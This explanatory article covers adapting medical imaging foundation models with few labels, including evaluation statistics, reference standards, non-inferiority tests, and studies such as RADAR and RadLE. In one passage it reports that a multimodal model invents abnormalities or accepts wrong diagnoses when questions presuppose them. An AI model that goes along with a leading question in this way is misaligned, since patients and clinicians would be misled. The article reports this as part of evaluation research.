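# Adapting foundation models to a hospital with few labelled images: how many are needed for specialist-level diagnosis

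## What it means to adapt a general model to one hospital

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and other people adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term and gave as examples two language models and one model of images and text. Foundation models suit medical imaging because images are plentiful but expert labels are scarce. Adaptation is any use of local images or labels to make such a model work better at one site or on one task. It might give a hospital with a hundred labelled images a diagnostic tool that would otherwise need tens of thousands.

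Suppose such a hospital has downloaded a pretrained model and wants to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Its archive holds thousands of chest radiographs without usable labels, and one of its radiologists has time to label a hundred.

### From pretraining to a local classifier

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training, happens before the hospital is involved. *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest X-ray Models using Less Data* (Chen, Nabulsi and colleagues, 2022) used 821,544 chest radiographs from India and the United States. According to *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development* (Uddin and Sellergren, 2022), the network trained first on non-medical images, then on radiographs that software had labelled normal or abnormal from the text of the radiology reports. In this second stage, it learned to represent images with the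 same label similarly and images with different labels differently.

The hospital starts by running each radiograph through the model and keeping the output, a list of numbers called an embedding. The list has between 512 and 1,536 entries in the 18 public models that Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*. Computing embeddings requires no labels, so the hospital can do it for its whole archive.

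Then the radiologist labels the hundred images, and the hospital fits a small classifier to the embeddings. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of effusion. The foundation model's own weights stay fixed, whereas fine-tuning would change them. With 768 numbers per image and only a hundred images, even a linear probe can fit almost any labelling perfectly, including a random one. Good performance on the training images is therefore no evidence that the probe will work on new ones, so the hospital has to hold back some of its hundred labelled images for testing.

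The unlabelled radiographs can also help. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) added 24 unlabelled images per class to a handful of labelled ones. Average accuracy rose by 10.9% with one labelled image per class, but by only 0.3% with sixteen. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) adapts a general model using the metadata attached to images instead of labels.

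Researchers use the word "adaptation" in different senses, which affects how many studies a review counts. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies under a narrower definition that excludes an ordinary linear probe used on its own. Its totals therefore leave out studies that tried only this method, the simplest one available to a hospital.

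### Where the pretrained models came from

Researchers began with models trained on everyday photographs, usually from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled pictures. This was rare at first, and *A scoping review of transfer learning research on medical image analysis* (2020) reports that an earlier survey, which ran to early 2017, had found only a few medical examples. By 2019 the practice was the default. That year, in *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues tested it on two large medical tasks and found that it gave little benefit, and that small, simple models did about as well. Because both tasks were large, the result is weaker evidence about a hospital with a hundred labels.

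The next step was to pretrain on medical images as well. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) pretrained on photographs, then on unlabelled medical images, and finally fine-tuned on labelled ones. General multimodal models, which take both images and text, followed, along with medical versions of them. For *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google further trained the image encoder of its general Gemma 3 model on over 33 million medical image-text pairs. About 32.6 million of these used patches of microscope slides, and some 635,000 covered all other kinds of image. In *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the small version's score for locating structures on chest radiographs rose from 3.1 to 38.0 out of 100, while Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, scored 39.1. A hospital can therefore no longer assume that a medical model is a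 better starting point than a general one.

Research on adaptation has grown along with the models. The review by Phuntsho and colleagues includes no studies from before 2023, 26 from 2023, 130 from 2024, 261 from 2025 and 288 from the first seven months of 2026.

### The measures

Suppose the hospital tests its classifier on nine radiographs. Four show an effusion, and the classifier gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other five get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

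AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one. Here, the diseased case scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

To act on the scores, the hospital must choose a threshold. If it flags everything above 0.5, it catches three of the four effusions, a sensitivity of 75%, and clears four of the five healthy patients, a specificity of 80%. If it lowers the threshold to 0.25, sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 60%. The AUROC is 0.85 in both cases because it depends only on the ranking, so a high AUROC does not by itself give the hospital a usable threshold.

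Many studies with few labels report balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. In this example, it is 77.5% at a threshold of 0.5. Calibration is a separate property. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the patients it gives a probability of 0.9 have the disease. Only 10 of the 705 studies in Phuntsho and colleagues' review reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

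Some tasks require the model to outline a region rather than answer yes or no. The usual measure for these tasks is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and a reference outline, divided by the sum of their areas. If the model's outline covers 80 pixels of fluid, the reference outline covers 100, and 72 pixels lie in both, the Dice score is 2 × 72 / (80 + 100) = 0.8.

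### What K counts

Papers on adaptation usually give the number of labels as K, the number of "shots". K most often means the number of labelled images per class, so with C classes the total is N = K × C. The radiologist's 100 labels give K = 50 for two classes, effusion and no effusion, but only about five per class for 19 categories. A "16-shot" result on 19 categories took 304 labelled images.

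K can also count patients. In the *MedFMC* benchmark (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), one shot means the images of one patient for each class. The jaundice dataset has three photographs of each infant, so ten shots in two classes means 20 infants and 60 photographs. The endoscopy dataset has 3,865 images from only 80 patients, or about 48 per patient. Frames from one examination look alike, so a classifier will generally learn less from 48 of them than from 48 frames from different people. The chest dataset has one radiograph per patient, but a single radiograph can show several findings and count towards each, so the total number of radiographs may be smaller than K × C.

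Other studies count labelled examples without grouping them by class. In *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026), N is the number of labelled examples, from 1 to 30, and N = 0 denotes the model before adaptation.

Counting labels per class also leaves out the work of finding the examples. If 5% of the archive shows an effusion, a radiologist would have to read about a thousand radiographs to collect 50 examples, unless old reports or a rough first model can narrow the search. A random sample of 100 would contain about five. For a finding present in 1% of images, a sample of that size would have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no examples.

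Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, kept the total number of labelled images at K × C but let each class appear at its natural frequency. With K = 4, the average balanced accuracy of a linear probe fell to 54.4%, from 59.0% with equal numbers per class. The effect is greatest for rare, severe disease. Fazal, Qureshi and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Prototype Transfer for Zero-Support Medical Vision Language Model*, made 50 such draws at K = 1 from a set of retinal photographs, and none included either of the two most severe grades of diabetic eye disease.

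### Three kinds of distribution shift

A classifier that works on the hundred labelled images may still fail on next year's patients or at another hospital because of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes five types of shift, which fall into three groups for a hospital's purposes.

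The same anatomy can look different in an image when the scanner, resolution or imaging protocol changes. Embeddings carry much of this information. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner from the embedding of a chest radiograph. It was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. If most of a hospital's labelled effusions come from the portable machine on the ward, a probe may learn to detect the machine instead of the effusion.

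Patient mix covers how common the disease is, how severe it is, and who the patients are. Prevalence alone can change how often an alarm is correct. In the nine-radiograph test, three of the four alarms were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, but 1,000 patients of whom 20 have an effusion, the classifier would raise 15 correct alarms and 196 false ones. A hospital creates this kind of shift itself when it collects equal numbers of each class for training, as Castro and colleagues point out. Demographics can matter as much. *From Adults to Children* (2026) compares how six foundation models and two conventional networks handle a change from adult to child chest radiographs, which earlier studies had found to cause substantial losses in performance.

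Labelling convention changes when two sites would label the same image differently. For example, only one site may count a trace of fluid as an effusion, or trainees may do the labelling at one site and senior staff at the other. Formally, P(Y|X) changes, where X is the image and Y the label. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks this as the most severe form of shift, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues provide some evidence of its size. They had a radiologist check 480 labels from public chest datasets, and the radiologist agreed with 74.4% overall, 63.4% in one dataset and 86.3% in another. Convention doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since two radiologists reading the same 150 images agreed with each other on only 74%.

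The usual way to check for shift is external validation, which means testing the model on patients from an institution that supplied no training data. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm external validation in 173 (24.5%) of the 705 studies they examined.

### Three questions about the number of labels

How many labelled images are enough depends on the target accuracy. Three possible targets are the accuracy of the unadapted model, that of a model trained on all the available labels, and that of specialists. An adapted model may need very different numbers of labels to reach each target, and it may never reach some of them.

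The number of labels needed to beat the unadapted model depends heavily on how well that model has been set up. Models of images and text can classify without any labels, by comparing an image with a written description of each class. *BiomedAP* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 42.1% over 11 datasets for one such model, and 56.0% for the same model with better descriptions. Tip-Adapter, an established adaptation method, reached 49.1% with one labelled image per class, 54.1% with two and 58.9% with four. One label per class was therefore enough to beat the model with the original descriptions, but it took four to beat it with the better ones. Adaptation can also make results worse. In Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues' tests on retinal images, with K = 4 and classes at their natural frequency, the simplest form of Tip-Adapter scored 38.2%, while the unadapted model scored 56.8%.

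*How many labels are needed to match a model trained on all of them?* This question is about saving labour. Azizi and colleagues found that their approach matched strong conventional models with between 1% and 33% of the retraining data, depending on the task. Even 1% can be too many if the full dataset is large, since 1% of 100,000 images is ten times what the radiologist can label. Matching the fully trained model is also not worth much if that model is poor. Chen and colleagues' often-quoted reduction in labels of up to 688-fold compares two starting models, one pretrained on radiographs and one on non-medical images, so it does not settle any of the three questions.

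*How many labels match specialists?* This claim matters most to patients, and it is behind the best-known number in the field, Chen and colleagues' 45 radiographs for tuberculosis. It is logically independent of the other two. An unadapted model could already be as good as specialists, in which case the answer is zero. A model trained on every available label could still fall short of them, in which case no number of the available labels would be enough. The specialists' performance also depends on which specialists read the images, which cases they read, and what counts as the true diagnosis.

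## What counts as specialist-level accuracy

A model has specialist-level accuracy if its accuracy is no more than a stated margin below that of specialists who read the same cases. The study must judge both against the same reference standard, which is the diagnosis it treats as true.

### Where the true diagnosis comes from

Some diseases have a test that does not depend on anyone's reading of the image. A laboratory culture can confirm tuberculosis, and a pathologist can confirm a tumour under the microscope. For other findings, a study can ask a panel of specialists to settle each case, or wait until the patient's later course makes the diagnosis clear. The easiest option is to reuse the radiologist's original report.

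Most studies have measured accuracy against the radiology report, the easiest reference standard to obtain. In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) reviewed 535 studies of deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019. The reference standard was the radiology report in 66% of them, a panel or another specialty's report in 19%, and pathology in 9%.

Radiologists write reports to answer a clinical question and do not list everything that is present or absent. The journalist Philip Ward described a study from North Manchester General Hospital in which outsourced reports on emergency abdominal CT often left out structures such as the spleen, kidneys and lymph nodes. If a study counts unmentioned findings as absent, it will score a model's correct detection of an unreported enlarged spleen as a false positive.

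A more basic limitation of a single specialist's labels is that they cannot show that a model is better than that specialist. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The specialist flags 85 of them, along with 45 of the 900 healthy patients, so the labels contain 130 positives. A model that is right about every patient would agree with only 85 of those 130, so its measured sensitivity would be 65%. The specialist would score 100%, as would a model that copied all the specialist's mistakes.

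The reference standard therefore has to be independent of the readers in the comparison. If a panel sets it, the readers cannot sit on the panel, and the panel should not see the model's answers. Independence can also fail less visibly, when a model is trained on one hospital's reports and tested against reports from the same hospital. The model has learned that hospital's labelling conventions, which gives it an advantage over a visiting radiologist who follows different ones.

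Pathology avoids these problems but can make sensitivity look higher than it is. Usually only patients with a suspicious scan or symptoms have a biopsy, so a cancer that everyone missed may never enter the test set.

### Comparing a model with readers

Only 31% of the studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed used radiologists alone as the comparison. Another 37% compared the model with an existing model, and 17% made no comparison. A model can outperform other software without matching specialists. For example, NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) reports that Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, outperformed similar automated tools, but that result alone does not show how Merlin compares with a radiologist.

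When a study compares a model with human readers, both should read the same cases with the same information. Otherwise, one side may have had easier cases. The number of readers also matters, because specialists differ. If three radiologists detect 92%, 90% and 70% of the cancers in a test set, their average is 84%. A model that detects 86% is above that average but detects fewer cancers than two of the three radiologists. With only one reader, the result mostly reflects that person's skill. A proper analysis, called a multi-reader, multi-case analysis, treats both the cases and the readers as samples from larger groups and allows for chance in each.

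The readers' experience also affects what the result means. Kelly and colleagues warn that comparisons with non-experts can make a model look better than it is. A study that includes both trainees and senior staff should report each group's results separately.

#### Why a high AUROC is not enough

A specialist usually answers yes or no for each image, which gives one sensitivity and one specificity. A model gives each image a score, and its AUROC measures only how well those scores rank images with the disease above those without it. A study therefore has to choose a threshold for the model before it can compare the model's sensitivity and specificity with the specialist's.

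If a model has an AUROC of 0.913 and its scores follow bell curves of equal width in diseased and healthy patients, its sensitivity is about 61% at a threshold that gives 95% specificity. At that specificity, the model is far worse than a specialist who detects 80% of cases but better than one who detects 50%, so its AUROC alone doesn't show whether it matches a specialist. An AUROC of 0.913 is not unusual. The median in Kelly and colleagues' review was 0.903, although the tasks varied too much for that to serve as a benchmark.

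Researchers should choose the threshold on separate data before the test. If they pick the one that works best on the test cases, the comparison favours the model, because the specialists had no such choice. Reporting the sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold at least allows a direct comparison. The Chinese news site 环球网 reported 86.6% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity for DAMO COCA, a model for finding bowel cancer on CT scans without contrast. It also reported that the model's sensitivity was 20.4% higher than that of ten radiologists.

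### The non-inferiority test

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a model matches specialists, though studies often conclude that it does, because a small study will often miss a real difference. Suppose 50 patients have the disease, and the specialist detects 45 of them and the model 42. The specialist alone detects five patients, and the model alone detects two. The model's sensitivity is then 6 percentage points lower than the specialist's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 points lower to 4 points higher. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a model that misses 16 more of every 100 patients with the disease than the specialist does.

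A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the model. It starts from the assumption that the model is worse than the specialists by at least a margin δ, and asks whether the data rule this out. For sensitivity, the assumption is:

Se(model) − Se(specialists) ≤ −δ

The model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above −δ. When the model and a specialist read the same n diseased cases, the calculation depends only on the cases where they disagree. If the model alone detects b cases and the specialist alone detects c, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

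Now suppose that 200 patients have the disease. The specialist detects 180 and the model 178, with c = 14 and b = 12. The difference is −1 point, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the interval runs from −6 to +4. The model passes if the margin is set at 10 points but fails if it is set at 5.

Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, because choosing it afterwards would let them decide whether the model passes. The margin is a clinical judgement. A 10-point margin means accepting that the model might miss up to ten more patients in every hundred who have the disease. That may be tolerable for a small effusion that will be found anyway, but hardly for an early cancer.

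The model also has to pass on specificity, with a separate margin, because a model that flags everyone would pass if only sensitivity were tested. If the study has several readers, the interval should also reflect the differences between them, which usually makes it wider.

### How many cases the test needs

Even before any comparison with specialists, a hospital will want to know the model's sensitivity with reasonable precision. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the usual calculation, known as Buderer's formula. For a 95% confidence interval that extends L on either side of an expected sensitivity Se, the number of diseased cases is:

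n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / L²

With Se = 0.90 and L = 0.05, this is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 cases after rounding up. The hospital divides this by the prevalence to get the number of unselected patients it needs, which is about 6,950 at a prevalence of 2%.

| Expected sensitivity | Precision | Diseased cases | Patients at 10% prevalence | Patients at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
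| 0.90 | ± 0.10 | 35 | 350 | 1,750 |
| 0.90 | ± 0.05 | 139 | 1,390 | 6,950 |
| 0.90 | ± 0.03 | 385 | 3,850 | 19,250 |
| 0.80 | ± 0.05 | 246 | 2,460 | 12,300 |
| 0.95 | ± 0.05 | 73 | 730 | 3,650 |

When a disease is rare, measuring specificity takes far fewer patients than measuring sensitivity, because nearly every patient is free of the disease. At 2% prevalence, 142 unselected patients are enough to estimate a specificity of 0.90 to within 0.05.

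Clinical researchers use the same formula in ordinary diagnostic studies. *What is the significance of a new breast mass in women* used it with an expected sensitivity of 95% and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which required 73 women with cancer. About 20% of the women referred to the study's centre had cancer, so the study needed 365 women in total.

The formula is approximate and slightly underestimates the number of diseased cases needed. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a confidence interval 0.10 wide, it gives 139, while a table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* lists 158. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* uses exact binomial intervals, which are safer for small test sets.

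Testing a model can therefore take more labels than adapting it. Chen and colleagues' 45 tuberculosis radiographs are fewer than a third of the 139 diseased cases in the calculation above. If the hospital with a hundred labels holds back 20 effusion cases for testing and the model detects 18, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. That is too wide to support any claim about how the model compares with specialists, and it makes even a choice between two candidate models uncertain.

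Proving non-inferiority usually takes more cases still. If the model and the specialist are truly equally sensitive, the number of diseased cases that gives an 80% chance of passing is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

Here d is the share of diseased cases on which the two disagree. In the example with 200 patients, d was 26/200, or 0.13. At that value, a 10-point margin requires about 102 diseased cases, and a 5-point margin about 408. At 2% prevalence, finding 408 diseased cases requires about 20,400 unselected patients.

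A hospital can avoid labelling thousands of healthy patients by searching its archive for diseased ones. But if it searches old reports for "effusion", it will find the effusions that radiologists noticed, which are probably the easier ones, and the model's sensitivity will look too high. Searching laboratory or surgical records is less likely to favour cases that were obvious on the image, but these records do not exist for every disease.

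Only 5% of the studies in Kelly and colleagues' review mentioned a power analysis, a calculation of how many cases a study needs to detect or rule out a given difference. The median study had 460 patients in total.

### RADAR

RADAR is an abdominal CT model that Alibaba's DAMO Academy and the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University School of Medicine published in *Science* in September 2026. Its developers call it expert-level. According to their summary, *RADAR*, they trained it on more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced CT examinations and 15 million image-text pairs, each pair covering one part of the anatomy. The text came from clinical reports, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The model covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures.

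新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, explains the method. RADAR divides the abdomen into organs and learns to match each organ with the part of the report that describes it. To check for a finding, it compares the organ's image with a phrase stating that the finding is present and another stating that it is absent. The same report gives these results:

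| Test | Findings | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 39,160 examinations at the developers' own site | 146 | 0.913 on average |
| Eight outside centres | 68 to 136 per centre | about 0.895 on average |
| Two groups of patients with pathology as the reference standard | Liver, pancreatic, stomach and bowel cancer | 0.891 to 0.984 |
| 27,267 emergency CT examinations | 17 acute conditions | 0.904 on average |

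These are large tests, and 财闻's *杭州研发全球首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) adds that the internal cases were consecutive, so the researchers did not handpick them. The drop from 0.913 to 0.895 at outside centres is small, but the two averages cover different sets of findings. None of the four results compares RADAR with a radiologist.

The claim that RADAR has expert-level accuracy rests on a separate reader study. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, RADAR and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions (11 senior and 15 junior) each read the CT scans of the same 300 patients. On average, RADAR performed better than all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the senior ones, while the other three seniors did slightly better than RADAR. This puts it above the median senior radiologist in the study.

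That result is strong by the standards of the field, because it uses many readers from many hospitals and the model and the readers assessed the same patients. But neither the developers' summary nor the reports by 澎湃新闻 and 新智元 give the reference standard for the 300 patients, the model's thresholds or a non-inferiority margin. A hospital relying on the claim should look for all three in the *Science* article. The study's public registration, Zhejiang University's *Rapid Abdominal Diagnosis With AI & Radiology (RADAR)*, describes an observational study with a training set, an internal validation set and an external test set. It doesn't mention a reader study or a margin, so it cannot show that the researchers set a margin beforehand.

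RADAR learned from reports, so the source of the reference standard matters. If the reference labels for the 300 patients also came from reports, particularly from the hospital that supplied the training data, the model had an advantage over radiologists from elsewhere. The tests against pathology avoid this problem, but the published accounts give only AUROC for them and no comparison with radiologists.

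The number of patients also limits the claim. If the 300 patients were a random sample, a finding with a prevalence of 2% would appear in about six of them. Even if RADAR detected all six, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 54% to 100%. The study can support a claim about average performance over many findings, but a hospital that wants to use the model for one disease needs a separate test for that disease.

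The study also found that with RADAR's assistance, radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%. This is useful evidence for a hospital that plans to use the model as an aid, but it doesn't show that the model alone is as accurate as a specialist. A model could improve radiologists' work by catching what they tend to miss, even if it were worse than them overall.

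### Reading in a study and reading in a clinic

In a retrospective reader study, specialists typically record what they see in old images. In a clinic, diagnosis usually also draws on the patient's complaint, medical history and laboratory results, as 澎湃新闻 notes in its report on RADAR. Earlier scans can matter just as much. A radiologist without them may have to call a small liver lesion suspicious, but one who can see that it has not changed in five years can usually call it benign. A model that matches specialists on the images alone may therefore still be worse at diagnosis than the same specialists in a clinic.

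Other differences favour the model in the clinic. Radiologists in a study can usually concentrate on the task, whereas fatigue and interruptions probably cause some misses in routine work. Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, told 新智元 that the department handles four to five thousand CT scans a day and that a senior doctor needs 20 to 30 minutes for a single abdominal scan. Researchers also often add diseased cases to the test set, so study readers may expect more disease than usual and flag doubtful cases more readily. It is hard to predict which of these effects will be larger, and the answer may differ between a chest radiograph and an abdominal CT.

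A more direct test is to run the model in the background on new patients while radiologists read as usual, then compare both with the final diagnosis. Such tests are rare. Of the 535 studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, 13 were prospective, and only one of these evaluated a model in real-world use. Running the model takes little effort, and most of the work is following up patients whom neither the model nor the radiologist flagged, which the hospital must do to find out how many cases both missed.

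## Choosing the starting model and testing it without local labels

Before adapting a model, a hospital should measure how accurate it already is on local cases. Labelled images have to close the gap between that accuracy and the target, and sometimes there is no gap. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) cites CheXzero, a 2022 model for chest radiographs that reached expert-level detection after learning only from images and their reports. RADAR, also without hand-labelled images, outperformed most of the radiologists in its reader study. A hospital that skips this measurement may label images it doesn't need, or credit the labels with accuracy the model already had.

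### Measuring the unadapted model

The hospital still needs labels to score the model's answers, but the model doesn't learn from them, so all 100 labelled radiographs can be used for testing. If 50 of them show an effusion and the model flags 45 of those, its sensitivity is 90%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. This interval is wide, but narrower than it would be with only 20 effusions held back for testing.

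Only a model that works with text can give a diagnosis without local labels. The hospital can ask a general multimodal model a question, or have a model trained on images and reports compare each radiograph with a written description. Many medical models, including the retinal model RETFound, only turn an image into an embedding. The hospital must fit a classifier before it can test these models, so the first test is a linear probe trained on a few labels.

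The BiomedAP results showed that the wording alone can greatly change an unadapted model's accuracy, so the hospital should choose the wording using a few cases and exclude those cases from the test.

The hospital should also test the model with the kind of text its doctors will enter. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 brain scans from 320 examinations that radiologists had reported as normal. When the question was neutral, the model avoided inventing a significant abnormality in 87.7% of cases. This fell to 64.1% when the question assumed that something was wrong, and to 51.4% when it also named a location. On 246 scans showing a tumour or a stroke, GPT-5.4 gave a compatible diagnosis 99.6% of the time when the question contained the right diagnosis, but only 44.5% when it contained a wrong one. Request forms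 often include a suspected diagnosis, so a test with neutral questions could make the model look much safer than it would be in use.

### General multimodal models against radiologists

The best-known comparison on hard cases is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). In September 2025, the best model diagnosed about 30% of the cases correctly, compared with 83% for radiologists. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for radiology trainees.

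The second version, from 2026, has 200 cases and also takes confidence into account. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer with high confidence earns ten points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. A model that was always fully confident and right half the time would score zero, but it would score 1,000 if it answered "I don't know" in the cases it would have got wrong.

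Radiologists scored 988.7 on this scale. The best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone, so deciding when to withhold an answer accounts for much of the remaining difference. Open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and models trained specifically for medicine did much worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Newer versions of several of these models are out, and the test's developers plan to add models as they appear, so a hospital should look up the latest scores.

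RadLE is a poor guide to how well a model will do routine work, because its developers chose complex cases that radiologists struggle with. A model could do badly on it and still detect ordinary effusions reliably, or do well and still be unreliable at detecting effusions on a hospital's portable radiographs.

Models built for radiology vary as widely as general ones. Mall and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Harrison.Rad, cite a study in which radiologists at three hospitals compared reports written by several models. Harrison.Rad 1 had the lowest rate of invented findings, at 5.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Google's general model Gemini 2.5, and 19.3% and 53.8% for two other medical systems, MAIRA-2 and MedRAX. In a separate evaluation run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, reviewers rated Harrison.Rad 1's draft reports clinically acceptable in 65.4%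 of evaluations, against 79.6% for reports by radiologists. The model was about 14 points below the radiologists, whereas measuring it against a target of 100% would give a gap of about 35 points.

### What each kind of model asks of a hospital

A hospital can start from a model trained on everyday photographs, on one type of medical image, or on general images and text. SwinV2-tiny, trained on everyday photographs, has 27.6 million weights. RETFound, trained on retinal images, has 303 million. Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model trained on general images and text, has 31 billion in the version that Zhao and colleagues tested. At two bytes per weight, that version takes up about 62 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on a high-end gaming graphics card.

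| | Everyday photographs | One type of medical image | General images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SwinV2-tiny | RETFound | Gemma 4 or GPT-5.4 |
| Diagnosis without labels | No | Only if the model also learned from text | Yes |
| Approximate size | 0.1 GB | 1.1 GB | 62 GB for Gemma 4; GPT-5.4 runs on the provider's computers |
| Access to weights | Public | Often public | Public for Gemma 4, closed for GPT-5.4 |
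| Do images leave the hospital? | No | No | No with Gemma 4, yes with GPT-5.4 |

Computing power is rarely an obstacle with the smaller models. Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data*, measured six images per second for RETFound and 16 for their own smaller model, RETFound-Green, on the same hardware. At those speeds, an archive of 10,000 retinal photographs takes about 28 minutes with RETFound and 10 minutes with RETFound-Green. Old software may cause more trouble, because RETFound needed a version of Python that no longer gets security updates, which a hospital's IT department may refuse to install.

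If a model's weights are closed, the hospital usually can't extract embeddings for a linear probe or fine-tune the model on its own computers, and the provider may retire the version the hospital tested. Sending images to a provider also raises privacy problems that removing names doesn't always solve. Head scans show the patient's facial features, which is one reason few are public, according to *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2026).

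A hospital may be able to obtain a model without being allowed to use it on patients. Harrison.Rad 1.5, for example, is available for research, but Mall and colleagues state that no jurisdiction has cleared it for clinical use.

### Does medical pretraining help?

Pretraining on medical images should help a network learn features that are more useful for the images it will later diagnose. A retina with early disease may differ from a healthy one only by a few tiny specks, whereas a network can tell a dog from a car by coarser features. Pretraining on photographs may still be the better choice, because photograph collections are larger and more varied, and edges and textures matter in every kind of image. The two approaches can also be combined, as in RETFound, which started from weights trained on photographs.

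The type of medical image used for pretraining matters. In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) started with a small transformer network trained on photographs, trained it further on 100,000 unlabelled medical images, and then fine-tuned it on 75,312 labelled chest radiographs. With photographs alone, the average AUROC over 14 findings was 0.778. Further pretraining on chest radiographs from another collection raised it to 0.804, but retinal scans left it almost unchanged at 0.773 and chest CT lowered it to 0.761. A different network, ResNet-50, reached 0.803 with photographs alone, so changing the architecture helped about as much as adding chest radiographs. On radiographs from a Vietnamese collection, however, the transformer pretrained on chest radiographs clearly outperformed ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.914 compared with 0.852.

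#### The retinal benchmarks

Retinal imaging provides the most direct evidence, because researchers have repeatedly compared RETFound with much smaller networks trained on photographs. In *Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine pretrained models under similar conditions. One task was to sort OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, into eight categories. The other three used retinal photographs to detect glaucoma, grade swelling at the centre of the retina, and grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels.

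According to their summary, SwinV2-tiny ranked first on three of the four tasks. RETFound led only on grading diabetic retinopathy, with an accuracy of 71.15% against 69.61%. The detailed results do not fully match this summary. In one table, a different compact network has the best accuracy on OCT scans, and in another, RETFound ranks first on glaucoma. Either way, the compact networks performed comparably to RETFound, which is eleven times their size.

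RETFound's one clear lead is also less certain than it looks. Isztl and colleagues attribute it to the skewed mix of grades, since severe cases are rare. But if RETFound were better at rare grades, it should have scored higher on macro-F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct and counts every grade equally. SwinV2-tiny was slightly ahead on that measure, at 0.702 to 0.700. They also trained each model from a single random seed and reported its best accuracy on the validation images. This makes all the scores somewhat too high and makes it unclear how much of a small lead is luck.

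Pretraining mattered far more than the choice between retinal images and photographs as the pretraining data. On diabetic retinopathy, the pretrained models were on average 18.41 points more accurate than networks that started from random weights. On the OCT scans, the easiest task, the difference was 5.18 points.

A second comparison shows how easily such rankings can be wrong. In *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, Alutaibi and Alazmi (2026) pooled 11,223 photographs from three public collections and compared how accurately five models sorted them into seven categories. EfficientNet-B3, a compact network, was the most accurate at 95.53%, and RETFound was the least accurate. They withdrew this conclusion after auditing the data. Every photograph with diabetic retinopathy was 1,024 pixels wide and all the others were 512, so a rule based only on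 width could identify the disease with 99.98% accuracy. All five models had detected every case of diabetic retinopathy, which should have raised suspicion about the data.

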